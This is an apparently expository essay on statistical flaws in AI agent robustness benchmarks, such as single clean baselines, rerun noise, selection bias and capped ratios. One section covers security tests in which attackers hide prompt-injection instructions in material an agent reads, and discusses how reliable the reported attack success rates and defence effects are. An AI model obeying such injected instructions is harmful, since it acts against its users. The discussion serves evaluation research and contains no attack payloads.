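Most robustness benchmarks perturb every task but run each version only once, whereas rerun studies measure noise without perturbing anything. *AgentPerturb*, a careful example from October 2026, tests ten models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers long tasks in ordinary software. Each task has one clean version and twelve perturbed ones, made by altering it in three ways at each of four places. The agent runs once on each version, so every model has 25 clean and 300 perturbed runs per benchmark.

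All ten models scored lower on both benchmarks when perturbed. Their average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues attribute any difference within a pair of runs to the perturbation. *INFUSE* (2026) makes a similar claim about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It records one trajectory with the attack and one without, and says this pairing isolates the attack's marginal effect.

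Attributing the difference between one clean run and one perturbed run of a task to the perturbation ignores run-to-run noise. Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise, but by much less than you would expect from 300 pairs.

### Twelve perturbations, one baseline

The same 25 clean runs serve as the baseline for all 300 perturbed runs. Toolathlon grades each run as pass or fail, so each clean run accounts for 4 percentage points of the clean score, and a model's reported loss can change a lot if the result of a single clean run changes.

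| Model | Clean successes | Perturbed score | Loss with one clean success fewer | Reported loss | Loss with one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 28.3% | none | 11.6% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7 | 21.4% | 11% | 23.6% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 6 | 18.7% | 7% | 22.1% | 33% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 7.1% | 41% | 55.6% | 65% |

Xu and colleagues single out GLM-5.2 as the least robust model on Toolathlon. Its loss is 2.5 times that of its predecessor, GLM-5.1, but one clean run each would bring the two to 41% and 33%. (GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score of 34.0% is a puzzle, since no number of successes in 25 or fewer pass-or-fail runs gives that percentage.)

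If v is 0.1 in both arms, the standard error is 6.3 points for the clean score, 1.8 for the average of the 300 perturbed runs, and 6.6 for the gap between them. Perturbations with no effect would then produce gaps within 12.9 points of zero 95% of the time. The ten Toolathlon gaps range from 3.7 to 9.0 points. Agents that fail most tasks may well vary less between runs, but halving v only lowers the limit to 9.1 points, which is still above all ten gaps. On APEX-Agents, where a run can earn partial credit, four gaps exceed 12.9 points: DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 41.0, Qwen3.8-Max 27.6, GLM-5.1 22.7 and GLM-5.2 19.7.

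The shared baseline also makes the errors in the twelve perturbation types' gaps correlated. If the clean and perturbed runs are equally noisy, the correlation between any two types' errors is 0.5. Twelve positive gaps for one model are therefore much weaker evidence than twelve independent ones would be.

The clean runs make up only one thirteenth of all runs but contribute twelve thirteenths of the variance in the gap between clean and perturbed scores, so more clean runs would have removed most of that variance. Running each clean task four times instead of once would have added 75 runs to the 325 per model and benchmark, and reduced the gap's standard error from 6.6 to 3.7 points.

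### What the single baseline still supports

There is solid evidence that the perturbations, taken together, lower these models' average score. Each model has its own clean runs, so luck in one model's baseline is independent of luck in another's. If the perturbations were harmless, about half of the models would score higher when perturbed. Instead, all ten scored lower on both benchmarks. The probability of that happening by chance is roughly one in a thousand on each benchmark and one in a million on both. Averaging over ten models also cuts the standard error to about 2 points, compared with average gaps of 6.6 points on Toolathlon and 15.3 on APEX-Agents. These results apply only to the tested tasks. For Toolathlon, those are the 25 of 79 tasks for which the clean run and all twelve perturbed versions finished within the compute budget.

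The evidence for any one model is harder to judge. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Toolathlon, Xu and colleagues report 20 pairs in which the clean run succeeded and the perturbed run failed. They don't report how many pairs went the other way, but the published totals give an estimate. The clean runs solved seven tasks, each with twelve perturbed versions, which makes 84 pairs. If 20 of those perturbed runs failed, 64 succeeded. The perturbed score of 21.4% also corresponds to about 64 successes in total, so there were almost no perturbed successes on the 18 tasks that the model failed in the clean runs.

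The reconstruction is approximate because Xu and colleagues exclude unscored runs from their averages. For example, a score of 21.4% matches 64 successes in 299 runs, but not in 300. For each unscored run among the 84 pairs, there could be one more gain. If perturbed runs crash more often than clean ones, excluding unscored runs may also understate the damage.

The 84 pairs contain only seven clean runs, each counted twelve times, so the pairs are not independent. McNemar's test assumes they are, and for twenty losses and no gains it would give a p-value of about two in a million, which overstates the evidence. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), on security tests of agents, uses an old name for this mistake, pseudoreplication.

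A fairer test shuffles the clean and perturbed labels within each task. If the perturbations do nothing, a task's clean run is equally likely to be any of its 13 runs. The seven tasks had 71 successes in 91 runs. If the failures are spread evenly, the probability that the clean run succeeds on all seven tasks is (71/91)⁷, or 18%. If the failures are concentrated on a few tasks, the probability can be as low as 3%. This model's Toolathlon result is therefore weak evidence of harm on its own, but its 41-point loss on APEX-Agents is convincing evidence, at more than six standard errors.

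Comparisons between perturbation types are safer, because both gaps are measured from the same clean run, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Xu and colleagues found that, averaged over five models on Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request hurt performance far more than any other type of perturbation. Each type's average covers 125 runs, so with v = 0.1 the difference between two types has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

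Comparisons between models don't get this benefit. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on clean APEX-Agents tasks, but 54.1 and 36.4, respectively, on perturbed ones. Each perturbed score averages 300 runs, so Qwen3.8-Max is clearly worse than Hunyuan-3-High on those tasks. It is less clear that the two models are equally good on the clean tasks, where each score averages 25 runs. Their drops from clean to perturbed differ by 17.7 points, or 1.9 standard errors.

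Xu and colleagues also report that the ten models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks are almost unrelated, and that more capable models are only slightly more robust. Both results may be true, but noisy measurements of robustness would weaken these correlations in any case. The noise would also make it hard to tell which benchmark's tasks are more fragile. The average relative loss is 26.4% on Toolathlon and 21.8% on APEX-Agents, a difference of at most about one standard error.

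### Patterns that a harmless perturbation would also produce

Some of the more detailed findings in *AgentPerturb* would look much the same if the perturbations did nothing. For example, Xu and colleagues examined whether different perturbation types hurt performance on the same tasks. After adjusting for each task's clean score, they found an average correlation of 0.45 between types that alter the same place, 0.37 between types that share only the kind of alteration, and 0.39 between types that share neither. They interpret the generally positive correlations as a sign of shared sensitivity.

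But some tasks are harder than others, and one clean run is a poor measure of difficulty, so adjusting for that run leaves much of the difference in difficulty in the data. If single runs of the same task have correlation ρ, two harmless perturbations still have correlation ρ/(1+ρ) after the adjustment. With ρ = 0.58 from the earlier example, this gives 0.37. Differences in difficulty could therefore explain nearly all of the reported correlation. That leaves the slightly higher correlation between types that alter the same place than between types that make the same kind of alteration, a difference of 0.08 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.15.

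Another reported finding is that the subtlest change to a tool lowers success the most. For Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. With 19 pairs in each group, these are net losses of four runs and one run. Four losses with no gains would give a p-value of 0.125, even before allowing for the shared clean runs. The appendix calls the comparison descriptive, but the main text presents it as a result and offers an explanation for it.

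The same model's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average when perturbed, although the median hardly changed. A few runs that got stuck in loops account for the increase. The clean arm has at most 20 successes for this model across both benchmarks, so it could easily lack such runs by chance. If one success in 30 involves a loop, 20 successes will include none about half the time.

### Keeping only the tasks that the agent solved

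Evaluators often look only at tasks the agent solved without the perturbation, since it can't do worse on tasks it already failed. When they choose those tasks from a single clean run, even a harmless perturbation can look harmful, because the agent might also fail some of them in a second clean run.

Suppose half the tasks have a success probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. One clean run per task solves 45% of all tasks from the easy half (0.5 × 0.9) and 15% from the hard half (0.5 × 0.3). A quarter of the "solved" tasks are therefore hard ones that the agent happened to get right. On a plain rerun, the solved tasks succeed 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75% of the time, so a quarter of them fail with no perturbation at all. In general,

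share of clean successes that a harmless perturbation retains = average of p² / average of p = 1 − v / clean success rate.

In the example, v is 0.15 and the clean success rate is 0.6, which again gives 75%. The unsolved tasks show the opposite bias because some of them succeed on a rerun. An evaluator who has dropped these tasks does not see the gains.

*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of selection in its conditional robustness metric, which is the share of an agent's clean successes that also succeed under a given perturbation. Agents direct one to three simulated robots through jobs such as sorting a warehouse or making deliveries, while goals change, skills fail and users interrupt. With v = 0.1, an agent that succeeds on 70% of clean runs would score 86% under a harmless perturbation, and one that succeeds on 30% would score 67%. The benchmark includes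 much weaker agents, such as gpt-oss-20b, which succeeded on 5.7% of clean runs. At that success rate, even v = 0.03 would lower the score under a harmless perturbation to about 47%.

Bernat and colleagues warn that each agent has its own set of clean successes and that readers should consider the metric alongside the success rate, but this doesn't address rerun noise. They report that a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, retained more of its clean successes under interruptions than GPT-6.1-SOL or Gemini Robotics ER 2. An agent with consistent outcomes will retain more than an erratic one even if interruptions harm both equally, and only clean reruns can show whether Qwen3-4B was more consistent or less harmed by interruptions. The sample is also small. The three models share a subset of 215 runs, about 51 of them clean, so an agent with a 70% success rate has at most 36 clean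 successes to retain.

*MAGMA-Bench* has a partial control for run-to-run randomness, because a planned fault takes effect only if the agent reaches a certain stage and uses a matching skill. If the agent solved the clean task but fails the perturbed version before the fault occurs, the fault can't be the cause. Counting these failures would give a lower bound on how many of the lost successes are due to randomness.

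The audit of 30 failures in *AgentPerturb* also starts from clean successes. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Toolathlon, 20 of the 84 selected perturbed runs (24%) failed, which is almost exactly the failure rate in the example above, where the perturbation has no effect. On APEX-Agents, the audit covers ten failures, which can account for only about 3 of the model's 41 lost points. Most of that loss must come from lower partial credit or from runs not counted in the audit as going from success to failure.

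The auditors found that 27 of the 30 failed trajectories contain no sign of doubt about any value or conclusion, and that no agent suspected an altered input. If some of these failures would have happened without the perturbation, those agents may have had nothing relevant to suspect. The audit included no successful perturbed runs for comparison, so it can't show whether noticing a problem helps an agent recover.

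Individual trajectories can be much more persuasive. In one task, the agent must calculate how much enterprise value an acquisition adds. The answer is the difference between two price multiples, multiplied by the target's earnings, or (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. The perturbation deletes the 17.1 from a plan carried over from earlier conversation, although the figure still appears twice in a slide deck available to the agent. In the perturbed run, the agent answers 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0, the mistake one would expect from the deletion. But an agent might sometimes make that mistake even with the full plan. Running each version ten times would show how much more often it does so when the figure is missing.

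An evaluator can remove the selection bias by choosing tasks with one set of clean runs and measuring the clean success rate with another. In the example, the evaluator runs every task twice without a perturbation and keeps the tasks that succeed the first time. Their second clean runs succeed 75% of the time, and so do runs with a harmless perturbation, so the gap is zero. If perturbed runs succeed only 60% of the time, the perturbation has lowered the success rate by 15 points, whereas a comparison with the first clean runs would show a drop of 40. The evaluator can also swap the roles of the two clean sets and average the results. A stricter entry requirement is not enough, because 12% of tasks solved in three clean runs out of three still fail the next one.

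### Ratios that cannot exceed 1

Princeton University's *Methodology*, which documents the reliability metrics of Rabanser and colleagues, defines robustness to tool faults, changed formats and reworded prompts as the capped ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy described earlier. If a perturbation is harmless and the uncapped ratio varies around 1 with standard deviation s, the cap lowers the average ratio by about 0.4 × s. Rabanser and colleagues use 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from tau-bench, run each clean task five times and generate five paraphrases of each prompt. With v = 0.1, one run per paraphrase and 50% accuracy, an agent would score about 0.99 on GAIA and 0.97 on tau-bench even if the rewording were harmless. The bias is larger for less accurate agents because the same noise is divided by a smaller baseline. At 20% accuracy the tau-bench score would average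 0.92, so an agent can look less robust only because it is less accurate. Averaging the three capped scores into one robustness score doesn't remove the bias, since the cap lowers all three.

The cap also discards information. Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA* lists twelve agents, and eight of their 24 scores for faults and changed formats are 1.00, so a reader can't tell whether those agents did equally well under perturbation or better. Rabanser and colleagues describe ceiling effects in these two measures, and the formula creates part of that ceiling. The scores for reworded prompts are more informative because all twelve are below 1, ranging from 0.60 to 0.94. If rewording had no effect, about half of the agents would be at the cap, so rewording almost certainly lowers accuracy on GAIA. Reporting the uncapped ratio or the difference in points would avoid the bias.

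### What the benchmarks report

Reporting practice varies across three other benchmarks. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests two models in two harnesses on 20 office, travel and shopping tasks, with two runs per setting. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 perturbations to tasks that require a single tool call. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on ten purpose-built websites, with one clean setting and six altered ones.

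| Benchmark | Tasks | Clean runs per task | Perturbed runs per task | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentPerturb* | 25 from each of two benchmarks | 1 | 1 for each of 12 types | None on the gaps |
| *MAGMA-Bench* | 99, in three wordings | 1 per wording | 1 per wording and type | On success rates, not on conditional robustness |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 165 and 26 | 5 | 5 paraphrases | One standard error |
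| *ReliabilityBench* | 20 | 2 per harness | 2 per harness and setting | None |
| *AgentRobustBench* | 199 | 1 | 1 for each applicable type | 95%, for the choice of tasks |
| *StressWeb* | 149 | 1 | 1 for each of 6 types | None in the main results |

In the headline result of *ReliabilityBench*, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when prompts were reworded and padded with distractions. That is a drop from 155 successes to 141, out of 160 runs each, or about three standard errors. GPT-4o lost ten successes out of 160, which is also more than chance would usually produce. Both results come from the same 20 tasks, so they are weak evidence about other tasks. The findings about faults are much weaker. Gupta reports that rate limits, which make a service refuse requests that come too quickly, have the largest impact, with a success rate 2.5 points lower than under a mixture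 of faults. That difference is two runs out of 80. Gupta also suggests, based on the same difference, that a variety of faults may help agents adapt.

*AgentRobustBench* is the only one of the three that reports intervals for its gaps, typically about 7 points on either side. The intervals account only for the choice of tasks, because *AgentRobustBench* treats decoding at temperature zero as deterministic. That assumption is more reasonable here than for the coding agents described earlier, since single tool calls leave less room for runs to diverge than long trajectories do. But Rabanser and colleagues point out that reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so the assumption is doubtful for o4-mini.

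The intervals are too wide in another respect. Their widths match those for two independent sets of tasks, although both arms use the same tasks. This matters for the mildest perturbations, typos and paraphrases. Each of the 21 gaps in this group lies within its own interval, but all are positive, with an average of 2.7 points. A paired analysis might well have found a small real loss.

### Single runs in security tests

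Security researchers use the same design to test defences. They run an agent under attack with and without a defence, and report the change in the share of attacks that succeed. *Agent Security Bench*, published in 2025, reports 39 such effects, from testing three prompt-altering defences on each of 13 models. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, note that each effect is a single value, reported without a variance or number of runs. The median effect is 2.75 percentage points, and 32 of the 39 are no larger than 5 points. In their own experiments, changing only the hash seed moved one agent's result by 5 points. They used different models, so they offer the comparison only as an illustration.

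Bounite and Iklassov also summarize two other 2026 papers. *The window is in the reasoning*, by Jia and colleagues, reports that up to 35% of single-run labels on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, change on a rerun. *Attack success rate is not a number*, by Pathade, Patil and Pawar, finds that most papers on agent security report neither repeated runs nor variance, and that single runs can rank defences in the wrong order.

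*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 of its attack cases three times and concluded that its results were reasonably robust to randomness. The overall attack success rate stayed fairly stable, but individual cases changed outcome, as in the rerun studies. The number of successful attacks was identical across the three runs in 16 of 30 categories and varied by at most one in 27. These counts imply that at least 17 of the 60 cases changed outcome, with at least one in each of 11 categories and two in each of three others. The rerun floor is therefore at least 19%.

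### How many gaps exceed ordinary noise?

For each set of results, the next table shows the largest gap that chance alone would produce at the 5% level and gives a rough count of the reported gaps that are no larger. The gap limits use v = 0.1, with two exceptions. The limits for *AgentRobustBench* are its own intervals. Success rates in *ReliabilityBench* are too high for v = 0.1, so its limits use the largest variance those rates allow. The GAIA row assumes one run per paraphrase, and the last row assumes 400 cases per arm, the number that Bounite and Iklassov used.

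| Results | Gaps | Limit of chance | Gaps within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentPerturb*, Toolathlon | 10 | 12.9 points | 10 |
| *AgentPerturb*, APEX-Agents | 10 | 12.9 points | 6 |
| *AgentRobustBench* | 84 | about 7 points | 22 |
| *StressWeb* | 48 | 7.2 points | 15 |
| *ReliabilityBench*, rewording and faults | 5 | 4.8 to 6.7 points | 3 |
| GAIA, reworded prompts | 12 | 3.1 points | 1 |
| *Agent Security Bench*, defences | 39 | 4.4 points | 20 to 32 |

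Between 77 and 89 of the 208 gaps, or about two in five, are no larger than chance could produce. The proportion depends on v, which hardly any of these benchmarks measured. With v = 0.05, chance could produce only three of the APEX-Agents gaps and nine of the *StressWeb* gaps, but still all ten Toolathlon gaps.

The large effects exceed any plausible level of run-to-run noise. In one *StressWeb* setting, buttons that normally respond to a single click require a double click, with no indication on the page. All eight models lost between 19 and 32 points. *AgentRobustBench* found losses of 17 to 58 points when the first tool call returned an error and 32 to 51 points when tool names or descriptions were misleading.

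A gap within the limit may still be real. When Bai and colleagues added clutter and decoy elements to the code behind their pages, the models lost between 2.1 and 5.9 points each. None of these losses exceeds the limit for a single model, but the clutter probably does hurt these agents, because all eight lost points and the average loss of 4.0 points has a standard error of about 1.3. We can't tell from these results which agents it hurts most, because eight equally affected models would show about the same spread by chance.

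## Experiments that repeat both the clean and the perturbed runs

Researchers who repeat both the clean and the perturbed runs don't have to assume that a modified agent is as noisy as the original. Hu and colleagues made that assumption for most of their modified agents. Repeating both sets of runs also distinguishes tasks that always fail under a perturbation from tasks that happened to fail once.

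### Is rewording worse than rerunning?

In their August 2026 audit, Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of variation on the same 150 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. A program checks whether the model calls the right functions with the right arguments, so the grader adds no noise. Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.5 Flash) attempted every task ten times in its original wording at temperature zero, and five times in each of four rewordings. Two rewordings used the neutral labels and the closing instruction described earlier, a third collapsed extra spaces, and the fourth put a general instruction about using tools before the request.

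Across reruns, only one task (0.7%) ever changed its outcome for the 8B model, three (2.0%) for the 70B model and four (2.7%) for Gemini. Average accuracy also varied little between rewordings, staying at 71–73% for the 8B model, 82% for the 70B model and 80–82% for Gemini.

The audit's main finding is that rewording varies the results far more than rerunning does. The reported ratio is 58 for the 8B model, 11 for the 70B model and 16 for Gemini. These ratios compare two different kinds of spread. For rewording, Chen and colleagues took the difference between two rewordings on each task and run, which is −1, 0 or 1, and computed the standard deviation of those 750 differences. For rerunning, they averaged each run over all 150 tasks, then computed the standard deviation of the differences between those averages. Averaging over 150 tasks shrinks a standard deviation by a factor of roughly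 √150, or about 12, however stable the model is. Dividing the ratios by 12 leaves about 5 for the 8B model and about 1 for each of the other two.

The audit's appendix allows a fairer comparison because it gives the spread between reruns for each task. According to the caption, these numbers are not directly comparable with the benchmark-level ones. The last column below is recalculated from the published tables, and Chen and colleagues do not report it.

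| Model | Headline ratio | Task-level spread, two rewordings | Task-level spread, two reruns | Like-for-like ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 16.3 points | 3.7 points | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 10.0 points | 10.1 points | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 18.5 points | 11 points | 1.7 |

The table pools the reruns of the two Llama models, but the appendix splits them by whether the provider's server configuration changed between runs. For the 8B model, the figures for the two groups are 5.1 and 2.9 points, which would put the ratio between about three and a little over five. For the 70B model, they are 11 and 9.8 points, and the ratio is close to 1 with either.

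Even the ratio of 4.5 is unreliable. The reported spread for the 8B model is exactly what one differing run on one task would produce, so the whole estimate of its rerun noise comes from a single outcome out of 1,500. If that run had matched the other nine, the spread would have been zero and the ratio infinite.

The squares of these spreads are easier to interpret, because they are roughly the share of outcomes that differ. On average, two rewordings disagreed on 2.5% of outcomes for the 8B model, 1.0% for the 70B model and 3.5% for Gemini. Two reruns of the original wording disagreed on 0.1%, 1.0% and 1.2%. By the flip identity, subtracting the rerun figures from the rewording figures gives the effect of rewording. For the 8B model and Gemini, it is equivalent to three or four of the 150 tasks switching completely, and for the 70B model it is undetectable. These results are approximate,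 because the identity needs the disagreement between reruns of each rewording, and the audit reports it only for the original wording.

Chen and colleagues suggest focusing more on the wording than on further reruns when the gap between two models is smaller than the rewording floor. Gemini's 19-point floor applies to individual tasks, while its average scores across the four rewordings differed by at most 2 points. The 19-point floor alone therefore doesn't justify dismissing a 15-point lead on the leaderboard.

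The published comparison also compares rewordings with one another, not with the original request, so it doesn't measure a robustness gap. The counts of tasks that always succeeded give a rough estimate of that gap. The 8B model, for example, scored between 71.3% and 72.0% with the original wording and between 71.5% and 73.3% with the rewordings. No rewording can have lowered any model's score by more than about 1.5 points.

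Two other studies use the same measure for repeated and perturbed runs and find larger effects. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked models with web search to recommend products, such as the best software for managing customer relationships. They scored the overlap between two answers as the number of brands in both lists divided by the number in either. When they repeated the same prompt, the overlap averaged 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. When they changed "best" to "top" or turned a question into a command, it fell to 0.29, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.36. The overlap between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model given the same prompt was similar, at 0.33.

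The reruns and the paraphrases used separate sets of prompts, however, and some product categories may simply produce less stable lists. Jack and colleagues ran each paraphrase 20 times, so they could have measured the rerun overlap on those same prompts. (They work for Unusual, a company with a commercial interest in how AI systems present brands.)

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across ten identical calls and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. These models take no actions themselves, so the roughly sixfold ratio may not carry over to agents. But when evaluators use such models as graders, the wording of the grader's instruction could shift the scores.

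### Voice agents with an accent and a noisy café

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) repeats both the clean and the perturbed runs on much longer tasks. A simulated caller phones a voice agent to rebook a flight, resolve a human-resources request or get technical support. The agent completes the task only if the company's database ends up in exactly the right state. Before scoring, the benchmark automatically detects and reruns conversations in which the caller strayed from its instructions.

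The experiment included 12 systems. Seven chain a speech recognizer, a language model and a speech synthesizer, three use a single speech-to-speech model, and two combine a model that takes audio directly as input with a separate synthesizer. Each system ran 213 scenarios five times in clean conditions. It then ran a random 90 of them three times with a French-accented caller, three times with coffee-shop noise and three times with both.

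For each scenario, Bogavelli and colleagues subtracted the average of the five clean trials from the average of the three perturbed trials, which left 90 differences per system and condition. They tested these differences with a sign-flip test and used Holm's correction across the three conditions. The table shows the average change in task completion, in percentage points, and the number of systems with a significant fall.

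| Condition | Chained systems (7) | Hybrids (2) | Speech-to-speech (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French accent | −10.2, 5 significant | −8.6, 1 significant | −0.2, none significant |
| Coffee-shop noise | −10.4, 4 significant | −0.4, none significant | −4.4, none significant |
| Both | −18.4, 5 significant | −9.7, 2 significant | −4.9, 1 significant |

Half of the 36 comparisons were significant. The largest falls, of just over 31 points, came from two chained systems that share a speech recognizer, Nova-3, when the caller had an accent and there was café noise. Two other chained systems showed no significant fall in any condition. Chance can't explain the large effects. The variance between trials that Bogavelli and colleagues report gives a v between about 0.09 and 0.15 for task completion. With v = 0.12, the standard error for one system on these 90 scenarios is 2.7 points, and before the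 correction, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7.5 points. The smallest significant fall observed was 7.2 points, and the largest non-significant one was 6.2.

The non-significant results for the speech-to-speech systems therefore need careful interpretation. With an accent, the three changes average −0.2 points with a standard error of about 1.5. This is evidence of robustness, because it rules out an average loss of more than about 3 points on these scenarios. With café noise, the three systems lost 3.3, 5.5 and 4.3 points. None of these losses is significant alone, but their average is almost three standard errors from zero, so the noise probably lowered performance somewhat.

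To justify using three trials, Bogavelli and colleagues drew random sets of three from their five clean trials and measured how much the score varied. The 95% range for task completion was only about 3.4 points wide. But any two sets of three drawn from the same five trials share at least one trial, so their scores vary less than scores from fresh sets of trials would. Allowing for this widens the range to about 5.4 points, and using 90 scenarios instead of 213 widens it further to 8.3. Three trials were enough for the effects they found in the chained systems, but the margin was much smaller than their check suggests.

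The ratio of five clean trials to three perturbed ones (1.67) was close to √3 (about 1.73), the most efficient ratio for three perturbed arms.

They mistakenly state that 81% of the measurements for turn-taking, which scores whether the agent speaks at the right moment, showed significant degradation. Their tables show 29 significant changes out of 36, or 81%, but five of these are improvements. One chained system's turn-taking score rose by 0.12 with an accented caller and fell by 0.16 in a noisy café.

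Some significant improvements may also occur because the agent fails more tasks. With café noise, the task completion rate of the system built on GPT-5.4-mini fell by 18.7 points, yet its score for following company policy and reporting facts correctly rose by 0.118. Bogavelli and colleagues note elsewhere that an agent that never finishes a task has fewer chances to break a policy.

### Comparing whole outputs

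Success rates miss changes that leave the grade the same. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, by Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, compares the outputs themselves, using a method they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. The evaluator does the following:

1. Sample k responses to the original prompt and k to the perturbed one.
2. Turn each response into a numerical vector and measure the similarity of pairs of vectors.
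3. Collect the similarities between pairs of original responses, and separately those between an original and a perturbed response.
4. Measure how far apart these two collections are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
5. Shuffle the "original" and "perturbed" labels among all 2k responses many times, recompute the divergence each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed one.

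The shuffling requires no extra model calls. It has to move whole responses, because similarities that share a response are not independent.

In the paper's main demonstration, a model answers a healthcare question with and without an instruction to act as someone else. For GPT-4, four medical roles, including doctor and nurse, gave divergences from 0.20 to 0.25, none significant. The divergences for comedian (0.32) and conference reviewer (0.28) were significant, but the one for child (0.27) was not. Without an estimate of the divergence that chance alone produces, 0.25 could have been mistaken for a clear effect.

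For the seven smaller models, the medical roles had a significant effect in 7 of 28 tests and the non-medical roles in 6 of 28. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar conclude that smaller models are less robust. The seven medical results support this, since chance would produce only one or two at the 5% level. The non-significant results for the non-medical roles are harder to interpret. The test has less power when a model's answers already vary a lot, so it might miss a difference caused by a role such as comedian.

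A significant result means that the responses changed, not that they got worse. The test also detects only differences that the vectors capture. Two flight confirmations with different dates would have almost the same vector, even though one is wrong. The paper reports that p-values depend on which model produces the vectors and that long prompts make changes harder to detect. When testing an agent, an evaluator would probably learn more by measuring the similarity between tool calls or final database states than between closing messages.

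### Are perturbations interchangeable?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue for something close to the view that every harmless perturbation just adds noise to the task. If that were true, it wouldn't matter which perturbations an evaluator chose. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They ran each question in 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random clutter and two temperatures. They counted a model as robust on a question if it gave the same answer in all 24.

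Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure. In an analysis of variance, about 70% of the tests of individual factors were not significant, and no factor explained more than 0.5% of the variance in outcomes. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues infer that different types of perturbation are largely equivalent and may just be different ways of injecting noise. They add that no type of perturbation was consistently harder than the rest in ToRR, an existing benchmark of questions about tables.

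The analysis of variance is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the variance in single outcomes comes from some questions being harder than others, so even an important perturbation explains little of it. On the RewardBench dataset, the 0.5% of variance attributed to clutter corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points between the versions' average scores, which is as large as many reported robustness gaps. Clutter had a significant effect on four of the six datasets, while paraphrasing and temperature had no significant effect on any, so the results don't suggest that the perturbations are equivalent. The analysis also compares only averages, so it would miss a perturbation that makes some correct answers wrong and equally many wrong answers correct.

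The 24 configurations include no identical reruns either. Because the models sampled at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6, some answers would have changed even without a perturbation, and the experiment can't show how many. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10% to 34% of the variance in its outputs came from repeated sampling with the same model and prompt. If evaluators don't measure this variance, they count it as an effect of prompts and models.

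The models were much more consistent than they would be if every question had the same chance of success. On film reviews, they were fully consistent on 81% to 94% of questions, compared with 33% to 54% under that assumption. But a model that always gets the same few reviews wrong would also exceed this baseline, so the comparison mostly confirms that some questions are harder than others.

The paper's own results for two models also count against the claim that robustness mainly follows from accuracy. Gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

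Experiments on agents mostly contradict the idea that perturbations are interchangeable noise. In *EVA-Bench*, the chained system built on Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 10.9 points of task completion to the accent and nothing to café noise. One of the hybrid systems lost 15.2 points to the accent and 0.4 to the noise. Each system's two losses are measured against the same clean trials, so the clean score cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. In both systems, the difference is more than three standard errors. The speech-to-speech systems tended to lose more to the noise than to the accent. A perturbation affects an agent through a particular component, so its effect depends on how the agent is built.

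The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested also generally lost more accuracy to reworded prompts than to tool faults or changed data formats. The researchers injected faults with probability 0.2 and changed the formats at "medium intensity", so harsher faults or format changes might have reduced accuracy more than rewording did. On the general-assistant benchmark GAIA, they found no systematic relationship between robustness and task difficulty. This contradicts Ashury-Tahan and colleagues more directly, although noisy, capped scores could hide such a relationship.

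Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their claim to light changes in a prompt and explicitly exclude tool use. Within that range, they may be right that no single rewording is reliably the worst. But a rewording can still have a repeatable effect, unlike the random variation between reruns. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, the 8B model failed some tasks under one rewording and solved them under another, and its reruns suggest that these results would repeat nearly every time. Averaging out this effect requires testing more wordings rather than rerunning the same one.

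### What repeated arms leave open

When both arms have repeated, independent runs on the same tasks, an evaluator can establish that this perturbation changed this agent's success rate on these tasks, and by how much. To generalize to other perturbations, the evaluator needs a sample of perturbations, and likewise for tasks. If the effects of different rewordings have a standard deviation of 3 points, a test of one rewording has a standard error of at least 3 points for rewordings in general, even with a thousand runs. With five rewordings, that minimum falls to 1.3 points.

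*EVA-Bench* can simulate four accents and eight kinds of background noise, but the experiment used one of each. The accented caller also had a different voice from the caller in the clean runs, so the measured effect of the accent includes any effect of the voice. A second caller without an accent would have separated the two effects.

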